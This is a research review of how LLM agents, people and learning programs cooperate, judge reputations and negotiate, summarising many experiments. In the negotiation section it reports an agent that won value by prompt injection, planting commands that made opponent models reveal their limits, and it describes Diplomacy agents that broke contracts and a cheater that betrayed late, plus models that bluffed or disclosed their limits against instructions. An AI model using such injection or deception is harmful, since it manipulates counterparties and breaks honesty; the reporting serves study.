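The cooperation rates come from a simulation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). The simulated population had 100 members, who rarely made mistakes and all agreed on one another's reputations. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as what the helper gave up.

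Under image scoring, Ana's reputation depends only on whether she helps, so refusing to help Ben damages it even though he defected. To protect it, she has to help him, which leaves his defection unpunished. Under simple standing, she can refuse without harming her reputation. Under stern judging, she has to refuse, because helping a defector would give her a bad reputation too.

Stern judging works only if people agree about Ben. If Ana thinks he is bad but an onlooker thinks he is good, the onlooker will condemn her for refusing. Others may then disagree about Ana, so each disagreement leads to more. When Pires and colleagues let everyone hold a private opinion, cooperation fell almost to zero under a rule close to stern judging. Cooperation stayed at a moderate level under a rule close to image scoring, because onlookers could judge Ana without agreeing about Ben.

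All four rules let Ben regain a good reputation quickly, because they ignore his own record when judging his next act. However often he has defected, he only has to help one person in good standing. If the next person to ask him for help is another defector, what he has to do depends on the rule. He has to help under image scoring and refuse under stern judging, while simple standing accepts either choice. Under shunning, he stays in bad standing whether he helps or refuses.

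### Gossip

These rules assume that a reputation system already exists. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether self-interested LLM agents could create one by gossiping. No two agents met more than once, and each alternated between giving and receiving. Only the recipient saw what the giver did. The recipient could then post a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

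Helping can pay under these conditions. Let helping cost the giver c and bring the recipient b, and let δ be how much the next round counts relative to the present one. An agent that refuses to help saves c now. In the next round it will be the recipient, and if gossip has ruined its reputation, it loses help worth δb. Helping is at least as good when

δb ≥ c, that is, when δ ≥ c/b.

If help is worth five times what the helper gives up, the next round needs to count for only 20% as much as the present one. Zhu and colleagues set this figure at 99% in their main experiments.

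Six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip, but all eight helped in 60% to 100% of rounds with it. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never helping to always helping. The averages for three of the models are rough because their results varied widely across five runs. When the agents knew how long the game would last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

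Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and gave the agents no shared convention for reading them. Several models did worse than with full messages even when they knew that 1 was positive and 0 negative. This may be because an agent can use a sentence to explain that Ana refused Ben because of what he had done, whereas Ana and Ben could both get the same 0.

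Gossip also protected the agents against defectors. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as its record of refusing to help grew. In another test, two agents never helped, but they praised each other and spread false accusations. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair because they checked gossip against their own experience.

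All three of these defectors kept defecting, so the tests show that gossip can get a defector shut out, but they don't show whether it can help a reformed one regain cooperation. Under the strategy that Zhu and colleagues use to explain why cooperation can last, agents help only those who have never defected, so a reformed defector would stay shut out. This amounts to grim trigger applied by a whole population.

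### Language models as judges

People may ask language models whether someone behaved well, and AI agents may rely on these models to maintain reputations. To find out which rules the models apply, Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them, all from early 2025 or before, 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help. Nearly all the models approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing.

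The models' judgments differed in cases like Ana's. Most models judged it good to help a person with a bad reputation, but their judgments of refusing to help ranged between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Judgments also varied with the kind of help needed and with the names of the people involved, which suggested their gender and background.

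The researchers then told some of the models that their verdicts could influence others and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. These models moved toward image scoring. In the simulation with public reputations, this shift would have reduced cooperation for a model that started near simple standing, but it would have made cooperation more robust where people's opinions differed. The simulation assumes everyone adopts one model's verdicts, so it shows the largest effect such advice could have.

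Judging is harder in groups, because a single contribution benefits everyone, including any defectors. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, modelled a three-player public goods game and found 128 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy that sustained high cooperation even when contributing brought very little collective gain. In all of them, players contribute if both partners have good reputations, and a player in good standing withholds its contribution if exactly one partner has a bad reputation. That refusal must count as good under the judging rule, even though it also hurts the partner with a good reputation.

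Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge moves in this game. Given only the basic facts, both models came close to image scoring, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals. When the researchers explained what kinds of rules sustain cooperation, the models became more willing to approve a refusal, especially if both partners had bad reputations. If only one did, the models still usually disapproved. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" as judges and unreliable at preventing exploitation.

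### Unforgiving players and lenient judges

GPT-4 would not cooperate again after a partner defected once, while GPT-5 disapproved of players who refused to cooperate with a defector. The difference between models does not fully explain this contrast, because recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games also defected against most partners who had just defected.

Players and judges face different decisions. A player has to protect its own score, often under instructions to maximise it, and can avoid being exploited again by defecting. A judge only has to say whether an act was good, and loses nothing if someone else is generous to a defector.

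"Forgiving" is also a misleading description of these judges. They disapproved of both the original defection and the punishment, because the punishment was a defection too. A model that treats every defection as bad can therefore be harsh as a player and lenient as a judge without being inconsistent.

The combination could still be harmful. If Ana refuses to help Ben because he defected, and the judge marks her down for it, the next agent will refuse to help Ana and lose its own reputation. One defection can then damage the reputations of a chain of agents that refused help only as punishment.

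Testing this explanation would require a game in which the same model both plays and judges. The gossip experiment comes closest, because its agents did both. When they saw a defection, the reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the other models mostly commented neutrally. But the reported tones combine refusals to help defectors with refusals to help cooperators, and the explanation depends on the difference between them.

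### What makes reform believable?

An offender who plans to defect again can apologise in words as easily as one who has reformed, but large enough compensation can distinguish the two. With the standard penalties in the apology study, an offender who regains the victim's trust and then defects again avoids a 6-point penalty once. An offender who intends to keep cooperating saves 4 points in every round, for an average total of 20 if the continuation probability is 0.8. A payment of between 6 and 20 points is therefore worthwhile only for an offender who means to cooperate.

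The average payments were smaller than that, at 3.5 to 5 points, but the victims still cooperated in all 37 trials in which GPT-5.5 or Gemini paid. Perhaps the victims were responding to fairness, since Gemini's payments averaged 5 points, half the victim's penalty. The payments also had no lasting cost, because the trial ended after the next move.

An offender can also try to win back cooperation by continuing to cooperate while the victim retaliates. GPT-4's partner did this for nine rounds and earned nothing in any of them, yet GPT-4 kept defecting. GPT-4 did return to cooperation when it was told that partners make mistakes. Cooperating under punishment may demonstrate goodwill, but it also shows the victim that defecting is safe. Deutsch's reformed accomplice had the same problem when he didn't retaliate.

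Continued cooperation after a defection is good evidence of reform only if an unreformed partner would probably have defected again by now. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 10% chance that the reform is real, and needs that chance to be at least 27% to risk cooperating, the threshold calculated in the first section. If an unreformed partner would cooperate in half of all rounds, two cooperative rounds in a row raise the chance to 31%. If it would cooperate in 90% of rounds to keep up appearances, the victim needs to see 12 cooperative rounds in a row. If it would cooperate every time until the stakes were high enough, no number of rounds below those stakes would raise the chance.

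A public record spares strangers this trial period, but the defector needs chances to improve that record. In 12 of the 128 successful combinations that Wei and colleagues found, too many bad reputations can trap the population in defection. Under the strictest of these, players with bad reputations can regain good ones only by contributing in a group where both partners have good reputations. They will find such partners 81% of the time if 90% of the population has a good reputation, but only 1% of the time if 10% does, in which case almost nobody recovers.

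The other 116 combinations have no such trap, so a population can withhold help from defectors and still let them win back cooperation. Wei and colleagues found that the trap appears only when observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones, so reducing false accusations also helps. They also suggest institutions that restore a reputation after a period of good behavior.

An AI agent's record, good or bad, may be out of date once a company replaces the model behind the agent. Affonso found that cooperation can change sharply between successive models from one developer.

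## How do the strategies fare in negotiation?

Friendly AI negotiators close more deals than cold ones, but not on better terms. When AI agents can break their agreements, punishing the offender for the rest of the game removes nearly all the profit from breaking them. There is less evidence on people who bargain with a machine, and it is less consistent.

### From two moves to many offers

A player in the prisoner's dilemma either cooperates or defects, but a negotiator decides how much to offer, so a move can be slightly or very generous. Negotiators also talk, and the tone of a message need not match the offer in it. If they fail to agree, each side falls back on the best it could get elsewhere, known as its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

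Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a desk and a buyer will pay no more than $100. At $80 each side gains $20, and at $70 the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10. The total gain is $40 at any price between the limits, so they lose it only if they fail to agree. The seller opens at $100 and the buyer at $60. The table shows what might happen under four of the buyer's possible strategies.

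| Buyer's strategy | What happens | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match concessions | Both sides move by equal steps until they meet | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Concede first | The buyer goes up to $66 unasked, then both match | $83 | $17 | $23 |
| Threaten to walk away | The buyer calls $70 a final offer, and the seller accepts | $70 | $30 | $10 |
| Start hard, then soften | The buyer stays at $60 until the seller drops to $90, then both match | $75 | $25 | $15 |

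Matching concessions is the bargaining version of tit-for-tat. If both sides concede in equal steps, they always end halfway between their opening offers. A seller who opens at $100 and a buyer who opens at $40 would therefore settle at $70. Reciprocity keeps a negotiator from making one-sided concessions, but the other side can still gain an advantage by opening with an extreme offer.

Compared with matching, conceding first costs this buyer $3. That is worthwhile if it makes agreement much more likely, for instance by raising the chance from 80% to at least 94%. Starting hard gains the buyer $5, which is worthwhile as long as agreement is at least four-fifths as likely as it would be with matching.

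If the seller accepts the final offer, the buyer gains $10 more than by matching. If the seller refuses and the buyer leaves, the buyer loses the $20 that matching would have earned, so the threat needs at least a two-thirds chance of success to be worth making. A seller with another customer offering $75 will refuse. Even a seller with no other customer may doubt the threat, because a buyer who walks away from a price of $80 gives up $20. The threat is therefore subject to the same conditions as deterrence.

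Distributive bargaining is haggling over one price. Integrative bargaining involves several issues, and both sides can gain by trading what they care about less for what they care about more.

### A hard start between people

In *Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation*, Hilty and Carnevale (1993) studied the reformed sinner strategy in negotiation. They found that shifting from a tough stance to a friendly one, the "bad cop, good cop" sequence, was effective at drawing concessions from people.

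In the older matrix games, a similar switch only partly restored cooperation. A reformed sinner in the prisoner's dilemma has to keep cooperating with someone who may exploit it. Bargaining may suit the strategy better because a deal ends the contest, so a negotiator who softens needs the other side to agree only once. The hard opening also makes the later offer look generous.

A change in emotion may matter as much as its direction. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites work by Filipowicz and colleagues in which negotiators who moved from positive to negative emotion, as the lapsed saint does, won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout. This result doesn't show whether the lapsed saint would also do better than the reformed sinner, who moves from negative to positive.

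Vaccaro and Curhan list the effect of switching between warmth and dominance among the questions still to be tested. They propose using AI agents to study such questions, because people cannot reliably change their manner at a planned moment in a conversation.

### Warm and dominant agents

The largest test of AI negotiators used Axelrod's tournament design. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o mini. Every agent negotiated with every other in three settings: the sale of a chair, which involved only a price, and a lease and a job offer, which each involved several issues. This produced about 120,000 negotiations.

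GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). The next table shows how agents at the two ends of each scale differ, according to the researchers' regressions. For comparison, a completed deal over several issues was worth about 1,800 points to one side and 4,300 to both.

| Outcome | Warmth, from 0 to 100 | Dominance, from 0 to 100 |
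|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal, price only | Up from about 55% to 73% | No clear effect |
| Chance of a deal, several issues | Up from about 57% to 73% | No clear effect |
| Own points over several issues, all negotiations | Up 259 | No clear effect |
| Own points over several issues, completed deals | Down 61 | Up 41 |
| Joint points over several issues, completed deals | No clear effect | Down 11 |
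| Own gain on price, completed deals | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned more than cold agents because they reached agreement more often, although the terms of their deals were slightly worse. Vaccaro and colleagues present this pattern, and the opposite pattern for dominance, as general findings. In the chair negotiation, however, neither trait significantly affected the terms of completed deals.

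All of these effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in any outcome. Participants also chose their own wording, so the warm instructions may have been better in other ways too.

Warmth in this study refers to tone, not conciliation. One prompt, called "Mr. Nice Guy", scored 95 for warmth. It told the agent to thank the other side sincerely and often, to praise its reasoning, and in one situation to offer $0 for a table. The dominance score also combines different tactics. A prompt modelled on Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal* scored 100, and it combined high demands with ultimatums, personal attacks and lies about deadlines. The competition therefore cannot isolate the effect of a first concession or a threat to walk away.

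It does help reconcile two findings about people that Vaccaro and Curhan describe as seemingly contradictory. Jeong and colleagues found that negotiators with a warm manner did worse economically when haggling over a price, while Kopelman and colleagues found that showing positive emotion helped close deals. Both can be true if warmth makes agreement more likely but the terms a little worse for the warm negotiator.

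The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that the other model obeyed. The commands made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent later proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. Players in Axelrod's tournament couldn't use this strategy because they could influence opponents only through their moves.

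The overall winner's instructions made it work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and kept opponents from reading that analysis. The winner reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for its own gains, for joint gains and for its opponents' satisfaction.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents. People's ratings of the experience correlated moderately with AI opponents' ratings (r = 0.54). This suggests that people and models rate similar treatment highly, but it doesn't show that warmth leads people to make more deals.

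### How language models concede

A negotiator has to know what each concession is worth to match concessions well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by telling some LLM agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They conceded on what the other side wanted without consistently gaining on what mattered most to themselves, and the better-informed side often got less in return for its concessions.

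The final terms depended largely on the opening offers, not on the real value of each issue. Dollar-for-dollar matching has the same weakness in the desk example. Whoever sets up an agent can therefore gain simply by having it start with a more extreme offer.

People and models time their concessions differently. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes price negotiations in which the seller would take no less than $225,000. Human pairs settled at $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. People conceded in bursts and then held firm, scoring 0.64 to 0.72 on an index of rigidity. GPT-4.1 mini hardly held firm at all as a buyer, scoring 0.008, but GPT-4o mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the human range.

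The LLM buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, while people opened near the middle of the range. *LLM Rationalis?* treats this as a failure by the models, but that reading is doubtful because a buyer could hardly have opened at a better price within the range. The sellers give clearer evidence of weak bargaining, since several models in that role disclosed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

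In the same experiment, the model o4-mini bluffed by inventing an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. People's most common approach was to listen and ask sympathetic questions. They did this 30% of the time, while every model did it less than 5% of the time.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, LLM agents and programs that calculated probabilities from the game so far. Groups of people and groups of LLM agents achieved similar total gains, but the LLM agents made cautious proposals and accepted most offers, whereas people asked for more and were refused more often. An opponent that accepts most offers is vulnerable to a demanding first offer or a bluff about leaving, and comparing total gains would not reveal that weakness.

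### People bargaining with a machine

Negotiators can express anger to signal that they will not concede more. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents on Negotiations with Humans*, Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch (2011) tested whether this signal works when it comes from a computer. Participants knew they were negotiating with computer agents, which expressed anger, happiness or neither, in text or through a face. Participants conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, as earlier experiments had found with human opponents, and it made no difference whether the anger was written or shown.

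Anger has limits as a tactic even between people. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger drew concessions only from people with poor alternatives. In the desk example, an angry buyer might get a lower price from a seller with no other customer, but a seller with an offer of $75 can ignore the outburst. This suggests that anger's effect depends largely on the target's alternatives.

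In a small older experiment, *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, eleven people negotiated with a program and ten pairs of people negotiated without it. A human assistant passed on the program's moves, so people could not identify it. The program used a cooperative strategy in only 32% of trials. It earned more than its partners but reached fewer agreements than the human pairs, as a hard bargainer would in the desk example. Its partners also scored lower than people who faced a human opponent.

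Getting people to agree to cooperate is also easier than getting them to keep the agreement. In the experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair personas (*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*), fair agents reached agreements to cooperate with people in the conversation before the game slightly more often than people did with one another. Participants then typically broke their promises, though less often with fair agents than with selfish or cooperative ones.

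An agreement is worth even less if one side forgets it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, followed 22 people for a week as they dealt with chatbots that played friends or partners and made discriminatory or controlling remarks. The participants mixed gentle persuasion with firm boundaries. Being firm carried little risk because the chatbot didn't treat them worse afterward, but it also forgot or overrode the boundaries they had set. A buyer haggling with a forgetful agent would have the same problem, although the participants in this study were not bargaining over money.

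More recent experiments have had mixed results on whether people bargain with an AI as they would with a person. Vaccaro and Curhan cite several that found close similarities and others that found important differences, including one published in 2026 on alternating offers.

### Anger in dispute dialogues

In a dispute, unlike a sale, the parties already have a grievance. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 role-played disputes between people with 250 disputes between two copies of each of four language models. In the scenario, a buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The two argued over a refund, apologies and the hostile reviews they had posted about each other.

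The researchers gave the models a mix of personalities that matched the human participants'. A program then rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 labelled the tactics, including proposals, concessions, threats and appeals to rules. In the last column, a lower number means a mix of tactics closer to people's.

| | Average rounds | Disputes in which someone walked away | Average anger | Difference in tactics |
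|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 0.29 | n/a |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 0.50 | 0.102 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 0.47 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.125 |

All four models seemed angrier than people. Claude seemed the angriest and came closest to people in its tactics, including its share of threats and accusations, yet it never walked away. Gemini scored lower on anger but walked away from more than half of its disputes. These results suggest that an AI negotiator's angry language is a poor guide to whether it will walk away, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

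The anger scores may be inaccurate. In a sample dialogue from Kwon and colleagues, the program gave an anger score of 0.87 to a message in which the buyer thanked the seller for offering to remove a review, declined a refund and politely asked for an apology. The program may have scored talk about the grievance as anger. If it did so often, the models' high scores could partly reflect how fully they restated their complaints. The walk-away rates are more reliable because they don't depend on the program.

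### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

A deal matters only if both sides carry it out. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied whether AI agents keep their deals in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players move at the same time, and one player's armies can support another's, so rivals gain by coordinating.

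The agents negotiated by proposing contracts in a fixed format rather than by conversing, and each contract covered only the next turn. In one version a contract meant peace between two players, and in the other it specified every move both would make. Each agent simulated how the game might go with and without a contract and looked for deals that would benefit both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

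Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated cheating agents assumed that their partner would keep its word and chose their best response accordingly. They won two to three times as often as agents that always honoured their agreements. Without enforcement, always honouring agreements failed much as unconditional cooperation did in the matrix games.

The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further contracts with an offender. Others, the sanctioning agents, also worked against it for the rest of the game by choosing the moves that maximised

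own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning.

For example, one move might leave the agent with a 20% chance of winning and the cheat with 30%, while another leaves them with 18% and 15%. A sanctioning agent chooses the second, giving up two percentage points to lower the cheat's chance by fifteen. Refusing contracts with cheats greatly reduced the advantage of cheating. Sanctions reduced it further, and when most players used them, cheats won less often than the agents they had cheated.

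The researchers also tuned a cheating agent to get the best results against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others had little power to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. In games where it did break one, it did so on turn 82 of 101, on average, in the peace version. It won 53% of those games, though it was already well placed when it broke the contract. Over all games, it won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents.

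This late betrayal in Diplomacy is equivalent to defecting in the last round of a repeated game, and it suggests that the agent's near-perfect honesty depended on the other players' ability to retaliate.

Agents also give up some of their own gains when they sanction others, so each has a reason to leave the sanctioning to someone else. Punishment in public goods games creates the same problem, known as second-order free riding. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable, because agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating.

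### Where bargaining and the matrix games part ways

Punishment for the rest of the game worked well in Diplomacy, but grim trigger did badly in Axelrod's tournament. Three differences between the settings could explain this. The Diplomacy agents knew from a contract exactly which moves would count as a breach, whereas grim trigger punished opponents without warning. An agent that cut off one partner in Diplomacy still had five others, while grim trigger lost its only partner in the match. Diplomacy players were also rivals, so harming an offender removed a competitor, a benefit that punishment lacks in the prisoner's dilemma.

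The results on kindness also differ because a player in a matrix game can be kind only by making a move that lowers its payoff if the partner exploits it. A negotiator can be kind in tone and still refuse to lower the price, so it has less to lose. The warm agents' success therefore doesn't contradict the finding that unconditional cooperators get exploited. It more closely resembles the benefit of messages in repeated games, which also helped players reach an outcome that both preferred.

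A high rate of agreement is also different from a high rate of cooperation. Two players who both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma earn equal amounts, but two negotiators can agree at $61 as easily as at $80, so a deal can split the gains unequally. An agent that accepts nearly every offer would look highly cooperative by its deal rate while giving away most of the gains.

The main weakness of the negotiation studies is that few of them tested the strategies themselves. The large competition varied tone and general attitude, and most of the other experiments compared kinds of negotiator. To test the strategies directly, researchers would have to give the same AI agent each of the four concession rules in turn, keep its language equally friendly, and record how often it reached a deal and at what price.

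## Which findings depend on human motives?

Reciprocity can work without human motives. Simple learning programs with no feelings learn to cooperate conditionally when doing so brings a higher reward. But people cooperate in conditions where these programs stop cooperating, and they respond differently to identical moves depending on who they think made them. Language models can match people's average cooperation rate while following quite different rules.

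### Four kinds of requirement

Some strategies work as long as cooperation earns the other side more in the long run and the other side remembers enough to connect its own moves with what happens next. Researchers can show that these conditions are sufficient by studying a program that has only payoffs and memory. If the program cooperates more when the payoffs or the chance of another round make cooperation more worthwhile, its behavior needs no further explanation.

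Other strategies also need the target to believe, for example, that a threat is serious or that a concession is not a trick. Researchers detect this by keeping the payoffs and the partner's moves the same and changing only what the target is told about the partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did this by misinforming half of their participants about who they were playing.

Feelings such as guilt, anger and fear are harder to identify because they often favor the same move as self-interest. The clearest sign of such a feeling is a choice that leaves the player worse off and can't bring any later gain, such as giving up money to hurt a stranger the player will never meet again. A player might still do this on principle, so the evidence is stronger if the choice varies with the strength of the feeling, or becomes rarer with a partner that provokes less of it.

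An LLM agent might instead be following patterns in the human text it learned from. In that case its behavior might change when researchers alter the wording, language or units without altering the game. It might also stay the same when they change something that matters, such as the chance of another round.

The motives that Deutsch's generation proposed include beliefs, such as trust, and feelings, such as guilt. Fear combines an expectation of harm with a feeling about it, and the expectation alone may be enough to change a player's move.

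### Cooperation between learning programs

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with pairs of Q-learning programs in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learning program that remembers one round has four situations to consider (both cooperated, both defected, or only one of them cooperated) and two moves, so it stores eight estimates. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate and sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it made:

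new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose the program's current estimate for cooperating is 300, it earns 40 by cooperating, and its highest estimate in the next situation is 320. With δ at 0.9, its new estimate for cooperating is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (40 + 288), or about 304. The formula has no term for the other player's intentions or for goodwill towards that player.

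The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of programs for each combination of R and δ, and measured cooperation after the programs had finished learning. For human data, they used earlier experiments and ran new sessions with 240 participants to fill the gaps.

The table's third column uses the calculation from the first section. It shows how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for opening with cooperation to be the better choice.

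| Continuation probability | Reward R | Chance needed | People's cooperation | Programs' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | Never pays | 8% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 72% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 38% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 22% | 36% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 6% | 89% | 66% |
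| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 83% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 88% | 60% |

Both people and programs cooperated more as the reward (R) and the continuation probability rose. The one exception was that, when R was 48, both cooperated slightly less at a continuation probability of 0.95 than at 0.90.

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. The programs cooperated more than people only when the researchers made them try far more random moves during training, and then only under very favorable conditions. With a one-round memory, these programs cooperated 2 to 4 points more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. In most other combinations, the extra random moves made no difference or made the programs less cooperative.

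### Different ways of cooperating

Humans and the programs differed more in their strategies than in their cooperation rates. When cooperation was most attractive (δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40), tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of the estimated human strategies. The programs also learned tit-for-tat, but hardly ever grim trigger. They more often learned win-stay lose-shift or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected.

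Two programs that use win-shift lose-shift alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. With R at 48, each averages 36.5 points a round, compared with 48 for steady cooperation. The pattern can start when two programs keep defecting and their estimates for defecting fall. If both then try cooperation at about the same time, the reward raises their estimates for cooperating in that situation, so they cooperate again when it recurs. A program with this rule responds to cooperation with defection, so it is not reciprocating. Yet this was the most common rule in the two combinations where the programs cooperated most.

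Programs learned win-stay lose-shift more often when they explored more, but only if the reward was high. With R at 32 and δ at 0.95, 92% of them always defected. Two win-stay lose-shift players would not be in equilibrium at these payoffs, although Kasberger and colleagues say the programs defected even though they would be. A player who defects against such a partner earns 50 in that round and 25 in the next, when both defect, and then returns to cooperation. The total of 75 exceeds the 64 from cooperating in both rounds, and discounting the second round only increases the advantage. The programs' behavior therefore fits their payoffs better than the researchers suggest.

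The programs' choice of strategy also depended on how they were paired in training. In the main experiment, each program trained with only one partner, while people changed partners between games. When the researchers instead rotated the programs within groups of ten, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also fell below 10% in all but the two most favorable combinations, so the difference in matching does not explain the gap between people and programs.

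### Reciprocity without emotion

These experiments show that payoffs and a one-round memory are enough to produce retaliation. With win-stay lose-shift, they are also enough to produce a return to cooperation, which an observer might call forgiveness. The experiments do not show that people reciprocate without emotion, because emotion could lead people to follow the same rule.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when three cooperation strategies are stable among self-interested learners. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Grim trigger is stable when δ, the weight a player puts on the next round, is above c/b, and win-stay lose-shift is stable when δ is above c/(b − c). If b is five times c, these thresholds are 0.20 and 0.25. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a learner facing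 a tit-for-tat partner does better by always cooperating if it values the future enough, and by always defecting otherwise.

In simulations, learners reliably reached win-stay lose-shift, while grim trigger was fragile. When the learners chose among whole strategies instead of single moves, they moved from permanent defection to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. Some forgiveness can therefore arise because it earns higher payoffs.

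Indirect reciprocity has few additional requirements. Geng and colleagues found that a rule of helping only those in good standing is stable when δ × q is greater than c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. If b is five times c and δ is 0.9, q must be above 22%. The population also needs a shared rule for assigning reputations, but its members don't need to feel gratitude or indignation.

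Cooperation can arise even without memory. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes Q-learning programs that had no record of past moves, and so could not retaliate, but still cooperated much of the time when the gains from joint cooperation were large. They moved in and out of cooperation in cycles as their estimates of each move's value rose and fell. A high cooperation rate alone is therefore not evidence of reciprocity.

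### What people add

The most obvious finding that may depend on human motives is people's extra cooperation in the risky combinations. With δ at 0.5 and R at 32, a player can't gain by cooperating with any self-interested partner, but people still cooperated 8% of the time. Goodwill, confusion, or habits from longer relationships outside the laboratory could explain this.

Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people have practiced cooperation all their lives and can work out what others intend, while the programs start without either advantage. The human figures, unlike the program figures, also include rounds in which people were still learning. The gap between the human and program figures is therefore a poor measure of the effect of emotion.

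There is better evidence that people's beliefs about their opponent affect cooperation. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma online against learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on the type of algorithm they faced, and a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behavior better against the profit-maximising one. People may calculate more when they expect their opponent to calculate. But the two algorithms may also have played differently, which could explain some of the difference.

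The ultimatum game can separate anger from self-interest more clearly. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 in a single anonymous game gives up that amount and gains nothing later. The responder may be angry about unfair treatment, or may dislike unequal outcomes whoever causes them.

A computer proposer helps to distinguish dislike of inequality from resentment of unfair treatment. Someone who dislikes inequality should reject an offer of 2 out of 10 whether it comes from a person or a computer, while someone who resents unfair treatment has less reason to reject the computer's offer, because nobody chose to treat them badly. The comparison works only if a person collects the computer's share. Otherwise there is no richer person to object to, and a rejection takes money from nobody else.

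Rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game does not by itself show anger. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which an OpenAI language model played the game. The model rejected offers below 10% of the sum and usually accepted offers of half or more, much as people do. It could have learned this pattern from text about unfair offers. A difference in how people respond to human and computer proposers is therefore more informative about anger than rejection alone.

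Chugunova and Sele's 2022 review of 138 papers, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, found that people respond to machines with weaker emotions, think less about what a machine might be thinking, and cooperate less with it. How decision-making power was divided between person and machine had an important influence on these responses.

This fits the idea that weaker feelings reduce cooperation, as does Karpus and colleagues' finding that Americans felt little guilt about exploiting an AI. But people who think less about a partner's mind may also form different beliefs about it, and those beliefs alone could lower cooperation. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to measure people's feelings and beliefs before they choose.

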